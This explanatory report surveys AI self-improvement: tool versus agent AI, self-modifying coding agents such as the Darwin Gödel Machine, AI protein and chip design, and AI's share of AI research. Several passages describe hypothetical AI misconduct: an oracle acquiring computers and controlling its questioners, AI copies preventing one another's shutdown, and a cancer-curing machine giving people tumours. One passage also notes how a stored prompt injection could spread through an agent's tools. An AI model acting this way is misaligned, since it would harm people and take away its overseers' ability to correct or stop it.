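The recommendation might not be obvious. A complicated plan could turn the AI into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult it constantly and always follow its advice.

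One reader replied that a tool AI told to make a million paperclips and stop would not create an agent that went on making them. Armstrong answered that telling an AI to suggest a plan and then stop does not limit what the plan contains. Another reader found the scenario too vague because nobody had defined the point at which a tool becomes an agent, and added that future tools would probably develop from earlier ones that had not turned themselves into agents. Armstrong agreed that the distinction between tool and agent is clear only at the extremes. He thought the argument would hold in a simple invented case, but that it would take much longer to find out how far it applies to real systems.

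Armstrong's argument applies to an AI that considers every kind of plan, including plans about itself, but probably not to every planner. A program that searches only for routes between towns cannot recommend that it be given a larger role, and many of Drexler's services would be similarly narrow.

Another reader asked how to stop people from gradually making a tool AI more like an agent because each change seemed like a good idea. This gradual change is closer to what happened. Developers let language models run code and take actions because agents are useful, and no model needed to persuade them.

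Russell makes a related point about an "Oracle AI", which is only allowed to answer questions. If its objective is to answer accurately and quickly, it has an incentive to acquire more computers, and even to control its questioners so that they ask easier questions. Russell still thinks an oracle would be easier to control than an agent. In 2018, Russell recommended persuading developers to build an oracle first when asked what to do if superintelligence were certain within ten years.

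### An old economic pattern?

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA. This could be a single AI system or a collection of systems that did essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It might lack some human abilities, as long as this did not hold up research.

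Karnofsky's reasoning is largely economic. For most of history, more people meant more ideas, and better ideas produced enough food and goods to support more people. That loop weakened when richer societies stopped having more children. AI systems that do research could restart it, since their ideas would earn money to buy computers that could run more copies of them.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding thinks the loop never stopped, because people have always used their latest tools to build the next ones. The essay takes an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam, in which Intel's engineers design chips on computers that contain Intel's chips. Faster chips allow better simulations and design software, which help the engineers make faster chips. The company can do things that no unaided person could, and it uses those abilities to improve itself. Yet Naam observed in 2010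 that the company's growth was slowing.

Intel's human engineers did not get any faster, whereas the argument for an intelligence explosion is about what happens when AI replaces them. Vinding replies to this objection that other limits would soon appear. Even with a million times as many agents writing software, the world would still have to produce the chips and the energy. Better designs could double efficiency only once or twice, since most existing machines already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum that physics allows. Vinding therefore treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as the question of whether the whole economy can. Economic growth has sped up sharply before, but Vinding doubts, based on recent trends, that it will do so again.

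This argument gives more reason to doubt a sudden transformation of the world than to doubt a single dangerous invention. Doubling the world's steel production takes mines, power stations and years of work, while writing a new computer virus takes almost none of that.

### Where these writers disagree

Drexler's many services and Russell's thousand copies of one AI might look similar from outside, because both would consist of many programs doing research at once. They differ in whether the programs share an objective. If people shut down one faulty service, the others would have no reason to interfere, but copies working towards the same objective might have strong reason to prevent the shutdown of one of them.

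The writers also disagree about whether invention is itself the danger or a means to something else. Yudkowsky and Soares see it as the main way an AI could gain physical power, so strict control of laboratories might at least slow the AI down. On Carlsmith's list of abilities, an AI without a laboratory would still have persuasion and strategy. In Russell's ocean example, security would not help, because people want the catalyst and would release it themselves.

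Such differences affect what people think should happen now. In October 2026 Conitzer took part in a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. Suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws in computers to making sure that the resulting AI could not fill the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the members were imagining different futures. AI might become a much stronger version of current systems and stay mostly in the digital world. It might run factories and build robots in ways that people could still follow. Or it might think in terms that people could not understand at all, so that asking humans for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan. Conitzer finds hints of this last possibility in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, although a human reader can follow the steps the AI takes to gain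 power.

Writers disagree most sharply about how much physical experimentation invention requires. Russell takes a middle position, expecting machines to make science much faster but not instant. Like Bostrom, he accepts that some experiments take time and that simulation cannot always replace them. Accurately simulating a drug's effects, for example, would require knowledge of biology that nobody has yet. But a machine could run huge numbers of experiments in parallel and combine the results. Russell also suggests that people may already have enough evidence to devise a cure for cancer but haven't put it together.

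Yudkowsky and Soares expect experiments to be a weaker limit. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they accept that slow experiments could become the main limit on a fast thinker, but argue that it would look for ways to reduce the delay. It could find quicker tests, run many at once, or order a single bacterium that makes all the drugs it wants to study. It could also skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

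One of their examples is the Human Genome Project, which researchers finished two years early and $300 million under budget after improving their methods along the way. Another is Einstein, whose theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested it during an eclipse.

The genome project still took thirteen years, although human researchers ran it. Einstein's case is also unusually favourable, because astronomers had already measured Mercury's orbit. Thinking harder about old data works when the data contain the answer. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that existing data are not enough to design a new kind of self-copying nanomachine, because nobody knows enough about how the parts would interact with one another and with their surroundings. Even a superintelligence would therefore need good laboratories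 and a series of prototypes.

Needing to run experiments does not always make an AI safer, either. In another of Russell's examples, people ask a machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the medical literature and thought of millions of compounds to test. It then gives everyone on Earth tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

Most of this dispute is about inventions in general, which makes it hard to settle. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, proposes that researchers choose one technology, such as a space probe that copies itself. They would state exactly what the AI can do and what equipment it has, then estimate how long the work would take. Epoch AI reports that almost nobody is doing this.

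## Can AI agents make their own software tools?

The dispute over experiments matters least for software, because an agent can test code as soon as it writes it. AI agents have written and tested their own tools since at least 2023, and some now rewrite parts of the program that runs them.

### The tool-making cycle

Imagine an agent that prepares monthly rainfall reports from weather-station logs. It has a file reader and a calculator, but one station's old equipment produces logs that the file reader can't separate into columns. The agent might proceed like this:

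1. It opens the log, gets a jumble of characters and concludes that none of its tools can do the job.
2. It writes a new function, a short program that takes a log and returns the month's total rainfall.
3. It tests the function on two old logs whose totals it already has. The function crashes, because the station writes "T" for a trace of rain too small to measure. The agent reads the error message, changes the function to count a trace as zero and tries again. Both totals now match.
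4. It writes a short description of what the function does, what it needs and what it returns.
5. It stores the code and the description in a library.
6. The next month it searches the library, finds the function and calls it.

An agent that stopped after step 3 would solve one problem but have to start again next time. The description matters because an agent often begins a new task with no memory of the last one, and chooses its tools by reading their descriptions.

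Making a tool costs more than doing the job once. Companies usually charge for a language model's work by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent needs 20,000 tokens to work through one log by hand, 60,000 to make the function and 2,000 each time it uses the function. Three logs then take 60,000 tokens by hand and 66,000 with the function, while four take 80,000 and 68,000. The function therefore saves money from the fourth log on, and after a year of monthly reports it has cut the bill by about two-thirds.

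The agent has to estimate how often it will need the function again. If the station closes next month, the effort of writing the function will be wasted, and if the station changes its data format, the agent will have to fix the function.

### From Voyager to current systems

Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, wrote each new skill, such as making a pickaxe, as a small program. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a July 2026 survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues, describes how Voyager ran each program, collected error messages and feedback from the game, and revised the code until a checker confirmed success. Voyager kept the finished programs in a skill library for later tasks.

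*Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, a paper by Tianle Cai and colleagues from the same year, addressed the cost by having an expensive model make each tool once and a cheaper model use it many times.

Newer systems differ in what prompts them to make a tool. According to Ren and colleagues, ATLASS and PyVision write one when their existing tools fail on the current task. FRIDAY and STELLA also explore without waiting for a failure, by setting themselves practice tasks or searching for useful resources in a field such as bioinformatics. This can save time later, but only if the agent correctly predicts what it will need.

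Writing a tool's code is often easier than getting it to run, because software usually depends on other software and a function that works on one computer may fail on another. To handle both, a system called TOOLMAKER extracts a method from a scientific paper, installs whatever the method needs, fixes the errors and produces a function that an agent can call. Another system, Alita, turns existing collections of code into tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software.

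### Why a larger library can make an agent less reliable

The rainfall function passed its test, but suppose both test logs were in millimetres. Given a log in inches, the function would return a total about 25 times too small. The agent would see no error message and might then write a flood-warning tool that relies on the wrong totals. Ren and colleagues warn that an unreliable tool, once stored, can corrupt an agent's behaviour each time the agent reuses it.

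Choosing a tool also gets harder as the library grows. An agent may pick one whose description sounds right but which does a different job, and that mistake can spoil every later step. Reading the descriptions also uses tokens. A library of 500 tools with 100-token descriptions would take 50,000 tokens to read, more than twice what the agent needed to process one rainfall log by hand. Some systems search the library instead, and one called MemTool removes tools from the agent's working set. The survey infers this growing brittleness from how such systems work and gives no measurements of how fast reliability falls.

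Developers have tried several kinds of check. STELLA uses a separate critic agent to assess results. AgentOrchestra validates and registers each new tool before the rest of the system can use it. DRAFT rewrites each tool's description but not its code, since many failures come from a mismatch between the description and what the tool does.

Ren and colleagues advise against letting one agent both propose a change and approve it, because it could confirm its own mistakes. They also point out that storage can make an attack permanent. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page might normally disrupt only one task, but if the agent saves it as part of a tool, it can disrupt every task that uses the tool.

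*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes an experiment on agents that revise written instructions for their own later use. At each step, an agent proposed several new versions, and a rule either saved one or kept the old version. The researchers tested all the versions on unseen tasks. The agents' main difficulty was choosing among the versions rather than coming up with them. Adding safeguards let fewer harmful changes through but also made the agents miss more improvements.

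### How many tools does AI help to write?

The largest survey of agents' tools is *How are AI agents used?* (2026), by Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery for MCP servers, small programs that each offer one or more tools to agents. The search produced 73,338 candidates, of which 19,388 remained after Stein removed duplicates and used a language model to filter out entries that were not real servers. They offered 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

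To find out how many servers had AI help, Stein searched each one's development history for traces that coding agents leave. These include lines that credit an AI as co-author, contributions from known bot accounts, set-up files for AI tools, and mentions of those tools. One trace from the first month of development was enough for a server to count as AI-assisted.

By this measure, 28% of the servers had AI help, and they held 36% of the tools. Among newly created servers, the AI-assisted share rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude was the main AI in 69% of the AI-assisted servers.

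The search for traces misses code that a developer copied from a chatbot, because copying leaves no trace. Stein also ran a commercial detector on the documentation of 197 servers, and it flagged 85 as largely AI-written. The search had caught only 24 of those 85, so the true share of servers built with AI help may be higher than measured. But the rise in that share may be less steep than it looks, because a developer who switched from copying chatbot code to using a coding agent would count as AI-assisted for the first time.

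Even when AI helped make a tool, a person may have had the idea, planned the design and asked an agent to write the code. The figures are good evidence that AI now writes many of the tools agents use, but we can learn little from them about how often agents extend their own abilities unprompted.

Stein warns that when coding agents build tools for other agents, human effort no longer limits the supply, and tool creation "may scale beyond human oversight". The number of public tools had already grown about 36-fold in little more than a year. Tools that act on the world, such as by editing a file or sending a payment, rose from 27% of downloads to 65%.

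Public registries could also become less informative, because an agent that makes a tool for its own use, like the rainfall function, doesn't need to publish it. Stein acknowledges that this kind of monitoring will stop being useful if agents start building tools as they need them.

### Agents that rewrite their own program

An agent is a language model plus a surrounding program, often called a scaffold, that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. Voyager added skills to its library but, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes, did not rewrite the mechanism by which it improved. But a scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent that can program can edit its own scaffold.

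The idea is older than language models. In *Goedel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. The name honours the logician Kurt Gödel, who studied statements that refer to themselves. In practice nobody can prove such things about a system as complicated as a language-model agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced proof with testing:

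1. The process starts with one simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.
2. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
3. The parent studies the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Then the cycle repeats.

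The archive keeps agents that score badly because they may still contain useful ideas. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents before later versions overtook all the other agents.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on one of the two tests, the agents had built better tools for themselves. The original editing tool could only show or replace whole files, while the new one could show particular lines and replace exact passages. The agents had also started making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best.

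When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes instead, progress soon slowed. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements.

Later systems changed different parts of the process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to modify by how well their descendants perform, since a high-scoring agent may still produce poor descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent more evidence before each change, such as its attempts at two different tasks or another agent's attempt at the same task. Live-SWE-agent adds tools to its own scaffold while fixing a fault, without a separate improvement phase.

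The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed procedure for deciding what to change next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent rewrite that procedure as well.

The table gives scores on two programming tests before and after self-modification. SWE-bench Verified consists of real faults in open-source software, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages.

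| System | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified (part) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot (all) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot (all) | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Polyglot (60 tasks) | 50.8% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 78.3% |
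| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot (60 tasks) | 50.8% | 93.2% |

The last four rows come from Liu and colleagues, who ran both systems from the same starting agent with the same model. The higher scores in these rows do not show that later methods are better than the first Darwin Gödel Machine, because that system used older models.

### How much of the improvement is real?

Some of the apparent improvement may be luck. *DarwinX* (2026) notes that the same agent can get different results on the same tasks, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Suppose 80 equally good agents each take a 60-task test, with a 50% chance of passing each task. The best of them would typically score about 65%, which would look like a 15-point improvement to anyone who saw only that agent's score. Real tasks are less random than coin tosses, so the effect should usually be smaller, but *SEAR* (2026) cites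 research that attributes a substantial part of agents' apparent self-improvement to luck.

Small differences in benchmark scores deserve little weight. The Mendel Gödel Machine leads the Huxley-Gödel Machine by three tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench Verified, but its lead on Polyglot is much larger.

The best way to check whether an agent's gains came from luck is to test it under new conditions. Zhang and colleagues did this in two ways, and luck could not easily explain either result. They took the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench Verified and replaced its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the new model, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of 200 tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The evolved agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the original.

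However, improvements do not always carry over to other tests. When Liu and colleagues tested scaffolds evolved on Polyglot against the harder SWE-bench Pro, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's score fell from 16.7% to 13.3%, while the Mendel Gödel Machine's rose to 26.7%.

Large gains can also reflect a poor starting point. In *Hyperagents*, the score for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from zero to 71%. The first agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right one. *Organon* (2026) reports a similar effect in an agent that revises its own set-up while searching for better programs. In seven runs, the agent made no progress until it had changed its set-up. In one of these, the original set-up had failed to tell the agent's helpers what form their output should take.

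Fixing such faults saves people work. But an agent can fix a missing instruction only once, so an early jump in performance is weak evidence that the gains will continue.

### What the agents could not change

People chose the tests in all these experiments, and their choices shaped what the agents became. An agent that gains only by passing programming tests has no reason to keep its code secure or readable unless the tests check for that. A fixed test can also stop being useful once agents have mastered it. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents that wrote computer-checked mathematical proofs kept altering their code after mastering a fixed set of problems, but mostly varied the same few solutions. Agents whose practice problems grew harder progressed unevenly but did better on unseen problems, of which the best agent solved 45.1%.

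Humans also kept control of most of the search rules. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it kept its archive or chose parents. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite nearly all of their own process for making changes, but kept the choice of parents and the scoring fixed. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), a follow-up, still uses their rule for choosing parents. The *Hyperagents* team found that some improvements to how agents improve themselves carried over to new subjects, but state that their results do not yet show self-accelerating progress.

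The language model's parameters never changed. The agents found better ways to use a model that someone else had trained, and its abilities limited what they could achieve. With the same evolved scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and OpenAI's o3-mini 33.0%. The model also limits how well an agent can improve itself, because the agent relies on it to diagnose failed attempts from the records. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training code to produce a new model, but they left this for later work because training takes so much computing power.

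## Can AI systems invent new physical things, and who builds them?

By late 2026, AI systems could design some physical things, such as small proteins and simple chips, with little help. They still relied on laboratories, factories and the people who run them to turn most of those designs into objects.

### The stages of an invention

Suppose an engineer wants a lighter bracket for an aircraft seat. She decides how much weight it must hold, draws a shape and uses a computer to calculate where it would bend. A workshop cuts the bracket from metal, she loads it until it breaks, then she changes the shape where it cracked. Most physical inventions go through similar stages, and AI systems are much better at some than at others.

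| Stage | What AI could do without people in late 2026 | What people usually still did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a goal | Suggest ideas | Decide what to make and what counts as success |
| Designing | Nearly all of it for some small proteins and simple chips | Write the specification and correct poor choices |
| Simulating | Nearly all of it, where good simulators exist | Build the simulators and decide how far to trust them |
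| Making | Little, except in a few automated laboratories | Supply materials and run laboratories and factories |
| Testing | Some measurements, and much of the analysis | Run most physical tests |
| Revising | Many rounds on a computer | Arrange and pay for another round of physical tests |

Jedlička (2026) writes in *Quo Vadis?*, an overview of AI in science, that the human scientist's role can shrink to setting the objective, instructing the AI and supervising it. This is a better description of the stages done on a computer than of the others.

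Jedlička also separates specialised programs, such as AlphaFold, from assistants, agents, and systems that connect AI to laboratory robots. A specialised program does one narrow job, often very well, while a general-purpose model can plan a whole project and run specialised programs as tools. The best results with proteins have come from combining the two.

### Proteins

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body, so researchers often want a "binder", a small protein that sticks to a chosen target.

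Specialised programs such as RFdiffusion have for several years designed binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could also design proteins, using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding for all five targets.

凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that GPT-6.2 designed three-dimensional protein shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original RFdiffusion paper had reported 19%. The 10.9% is the success rate for all the programs combined, so it doesn't show how well GPT-6.2 would have done alone.

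The models did better at modifying proteins that already worked. They redesigned the binding parts of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. In a similar test on fragments of antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 new versions still bound.

OpenAI's newest internal model may be better at designing from scratch. On a computer-only test of building proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of its designs met the standard, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. But OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, a post about an earlier specialised model, calls such tests "often of limited value" because it is unclear whether higher scores lead to more useful proteins.

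Anthropic ran a larger laboratory test, described in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Two Claude models chose how to approach each target, ran existing specialised programs and selected the final designs. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 of these designs and found 354 that bound to their targets, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. Depending on the model and set-up, 22% to 35% of designs worked, compared with 10% to 15% in typical projects.

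While the models worked, people only approved requests for network access and permission to run code, fixed infrastructure problems and ordered the finished designs. However, they had chosen the targets and supplied instructions about 30,000 tokens long, so Claude did not have to work out the whole approach. Claude also had a lot of computing power, up to 12,500 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips in the longer sessions.

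The two companies used different methods and sets of targets, and some targets are much harder than others, so these percentages don't show that Claude is two or three times better than GPT-6.2 at designing proteins. In Anthropic's test, success rates for single targets ranged from zero to 90%. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein was confirmed to bind. The less capable of the two models succeeded on a target on which the other had failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

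A fairer comparison uses a target from an earlier public competition. On that target, 40% of one Claude model's designs bound, compared with 3.7% of the human competitors' entries, and the model's top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winning entry. This is good evidence that AI can match specialists at this task. But a binder is only the first step towards a medicine, which must also be safe, reach the right part of the body and do something useful there.

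### The dispute over AlphaChip

Chip designers first decide what a chip should do and how its parts should work together. They describe the circuits in a specialised language, check the description, and turn it into a layout that a factory can make. For years AI researchers concentrated on one step of the layout, macro placement, which is deciding where to put the large blocks of circuitry. Poor placement makes the wires longer and the chip slower.

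Google's AlphaChip treats chip layout as a game. The program places one circuit block at a time, gets a score for the finished layout and uses that score to improve. Google's researchers introduced the method in 2020 and described it in *Nature* in 2021.

Readers of the *Nature* article could not easily check its results. In *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, the chip designer Igor Markov objects that the article left out critical steps of the method and most of the data needed to repeat the work. Other researchers tried to rebuild the method and compare it with older ones such as simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer changes for the worse as it runs. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) compared Google's program with a stronger version of simulated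 annealing, using test chip designs that anyone can download.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied for Google that an earlier outside study had not run the method as published, in particular because it had not first trained the program on other chips. They again described the layouts as "superhuman" and noted that Google's parent company, Alphabet, used AlphaChip for its most advanced chips. They added that a second team at Google had reproduced the results before the company released the code.

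Alphabet's use of the program is strong evidence that its layouts work, since a faulty chip would be very expensive. But it isn't evidence that they are better than what people or older programs would have produced for the same chips. A second team at Google isn't an outside check either. Patrick Madden, one of the critics, told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the matter by running the public tests itself. He said "we would all be astonished" if AlphaChip did well.

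Part of the difficulty is that no single number measures how good a layout is. A layout must keep wires short, leave room for them, supply power evenly and avoid electrical interference. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) therefore proposes that programs learn what makes a good layout from those made by human experts. This approach treats the experts as the standard to reach, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that programs had already surpassed them by 2020.

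### Agents that design whole chips

Newer systems attempt the entire design. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave an agent a 219-word description of a simple processor and a simulator that shows how such a processor should behave. The agent then worked alone for 12 hours:

1. It wrote a plan and checked the plan by tracing instructions through it step by step.
2. It wrote the circuits and tested each part separately.
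3. It ran test programs on the whole design and compared every result with the simulator's. When the two disagreed, it searched the records for the cause. In one case, the processor was carrying out instructions that it should have skipped after a jump.
4. It produced a layout, measured how fast the circuits would run, and returned to the earlier steps to make them faster.

The final layout would run at 1.48 gigahertz, a little short of the 1.6 specified in the description. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance to that of an Intel Celeron processor from 2011. They used a design kit made for research rather than one from a working factory, and did not report making a physical chip. The result shows that an agent can turn a short description into a complete layout, though for a processor far simpler than those in current phones.

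The agent also made mistakes that an experienced designer probably would not. It sometimes treated the circuit description like ordinary software, in which each line runs after the one before, and so expected fewer lines to make a faster chip. It corrected itself only after seeing measurements. It also needed a very exact specification. If the specification did not limit the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. For these reasons, Krishna and colleagues, whose company develops the agent, think experienced people will have to keep guiding it.

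A second version followed within months. According to *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), the system designed an accelerator, a chip that runs AI models faster, in 80 hours. Other agents now work on analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals such as radio waves and take a lot of skilled labour to design. In *RFChipAgent*, Khodkumbhe, Feng and Rangarajan (2026) used a group of agents, supervised by people, to design amplifiers for very high radio frequencies.

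Individual successes do not show how often such agents fail. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this over 9,136 attempts by four coding agents to design or improve circuits that run small language models. The two best agents, which used the models Sol 5.6 and Fable 5.1, scored about 25 out of 100. The score multiplies the success rate for producing a correct design by the success rate for making a correct design faster, so an agent that succeeded at each half the time would score 25.

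Most of the errors involved the circuit's memory. For example, a circuit might save a result, wait because the next part is busy, and then save the same result again. The word it is producing at that moment is still correct, because the extra entry causes an error only when the circuit reads its memory a few words later. A short test would therefore miss the fault. When Wang and colleagues retested 69 accepted designs on new inputs and under new conditions, 45 failed.

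Agents needed 6.5 hours of work for each accepted design when they were told exactly where the memory first went wrong, and 13.4 hours when they saw only wrong outputs. The more detailed feedback requires an exact model of what the circuit should do at every step, and for a new kind of chip, someone would have to create that model first.

### A walking machine and a laboratory that runs itself

AI systems have also designed moving machines, though mostly simple ones. *Efficient Automatic Design of Robots* (Matthews et al., 2023) describes a program that designed a walking robot in 26 seconds on an ordinary computer. The program started with a virtual block that could not walk. A simulator calculated how small changes to the block's shape and muscles would affect the distance it travelled, and the program changed the body accordingly. After several rounds the block had legs. The researchers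 cast the design in silicone rubber, and it walked when they pumped air in and out of it.

This specialised program worked on a problem that suits simulation unusually well. A jet engine has thousands of parts that must survive heat and vibration for years, and no program can simulate all of that accurately in seconds. Although the program designed the rubber robot, people built it.

Some laboratories also automate production. The best-known example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which Szymanski and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023. It makes inorganic powders of the kind used in batteries. People give the laboratory a list of compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Software trained on published research proposes a recipe for each, and robots mix the ingredients and heat them in furnaces. An X-ray instrument measures the product, and other software works out what it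 contains. If too little of the desired compound has formed, the laboratory tries a different recipe.

Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) argued that the lab's software had misread many of the X-ray measurements and that none of the materials was new. In their view, many were known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the predictions assumed.

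The robots had clearly mixed and heated powders without much help. The disagreement was about whether the laboratory could correctly identify what it had made. An autonomous laboratory needs to detect its failures, or it will base later experiments on false results, much as an agent can build new software on a faulty tool.

### New inventions or new combinations?

Some people doubt that AI systems invent anything, since they learn from what people have already made. The A-Lab dispute is one reason for caution, because specialists may already know of something that a program labels as new. Design Conductor is a clearer example of rediscovery. Nobody told the agent how the processor should handle jumps, and after building several versions it settled on an approach that designers had used in an early processor of the same general type, as Krishna and colleagues point out.

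Claude's binders are new in a stronger sense. Anthropic required the models to check that each design was original, and included two targets from recent competitions so that Claude could not simply remember successful answers. Most of the techniques were not new, however, because the models combined, in various ways, specialised programs that people had built, and those programs generated the structures and sequences.

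The same is true of much human invention. An engineer who puts a known motor into a known kind of pump may still create something new. So it is more useful to ask how much a design differs from anything already known, and whether it works.

AI systems have gone well beyond what was known in mathematics. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model had built a counterexample, which it could not have copied because none was known.

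This makes it hard to argue that AI can only rearrange existing answers. But a mathematical counterexample is complete once it is described, and a computer can check the proof, whereas an equally original engine would still need metal, a workshop and a test stand. The difficulty of making things and finding out whether they work now looks like a bigger limit on physical invention than a lack of originality.

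### What still ties invention to people

Manufacturing is the most obvious limit. Krishna and colleagues report that an advanced chip costs well over $400 million to bring to market and takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. Sending one finished design to a factory can cost tens of millions, so engineers try to find faults beforehand, and this checking often takes more than half of the budget.

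Agents might shorten this considerably. Krishna and colleagues, who develop such a system, predict that teams using it will finish the most complex designs in three to six months. Their forecast covers only the time until the design goes to the factory. *AIChipBench* suggests that checking may be the part that agents shorten least, since so many designs that passed their tests turned out to be wrong.

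Engineers can reconfigure some chips after manufacture, so a new design can run on existing hardware without a factory having to make a new chip. The design usually runs more slowly than it would on a chip made for the purpose. Wang and colleagues chose a reconfigurable chip for their benchmark. Commercial laboratories can likewise make many different proteins with the same equipment, but some inventions need a new kind of factory.

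Slow experiments are harder to avoid. Anthropic notes that laboratory tests of new proteins still take weeks. Better designs reduce the number of proteins to test, but not the length of each test. If each design had an independent 10% chance of working, a team would need to test 29 for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 35%, it would need to test seven. Testing seven is much cheaper, but it takes about as long as testing 29 if the laboratory tests the whole batch at once. Better designs save time mainly if they spare the team a second round of tests.

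AI can also speed up the work around an experiment. Anthropic gave Claude the raw measurements from a chemical sample, and in 23 minutes or less Claude produced finished results that closely matched those of the laboratory that took the measurements. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement. But according to its records, a chemist spends only about two minutes on each measurement of the main type, so most of the four days was presumably waiting. Faster analysis would not shorten that wait unless the laboratory reorganised its work.

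Tacit skill is knowledge that people gain from practice and rarely write down, such as how a mixture should look when it is ready. AI systems learn largely from written material, so they may lack it. Krishna and colleagues saw a similar gap even in a task done entirely on a computer, where the agent lacked an experienced designer's sense of which circuits would be too slow. The agent could compensate by building a version and measuring it, but in a laboratory each attempt uses materials and may take a week.

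Robots could eventually provide both the manual labour and the practical experience. Robots in a laboratory like the A-Lab are reliable because they repeat a limited set of movements in a space designed for them. If a container breaks or an experiment needs an unfamiliar instrument, a person usually has to step in. Each new kind of experiment may also need new equipment, so automating one laboratory doesn't guarantee that another can be automated.

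Anthropic has deliberately kept protein design out of general access in Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, because the same skill could help someone make a biological weapon. Permission also explains part of the human role in Anthropic's experiment. People ordered the finished proteins, but ordering takes no scientific skill, and an agent with a budget and an account could probably do it. The companies that received the order would still have to decide whether to fill it.

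## How much of the work of building the next AI system can AI do?

Most of the work of building an AI model happens on computers, so AI systems face fewer physical delays there than in designing proteins, which have to be tested in a laboratory. By autumn 2026, AI wrote most of the code at Anthropic and led about a quarter of its AI research and development (R&D). People still chose most of the research directions and were involved in all the work that Anthropic measured.

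### Six kinds of work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the building of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, into engineering and research. A finer division gives six kinds of work, and AI has got further with some than with others:

- Researchers choose which problems and ideas to pursue. AI can suggest ideas, but this is where it is weakest.
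- Engineers write the code that trains and runs the model. At Anthropic, AI writes most of it.
- Researchers run experiments, often on small models, to find out which ideas work. AI can match or beat skilled people when someone has specified the experiment well.
- Someone collects, filters and writes the data that the model will learn from. Companies use AI to produce and grade some of this material, but *When AI builds itself* gives no figures for it.
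- The company trains the model on a very large number of chips. AI can find faults in a training run, but it does not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.
- Researchers evaluate the result. AI marks many of the tests but is poor at designing new ones.

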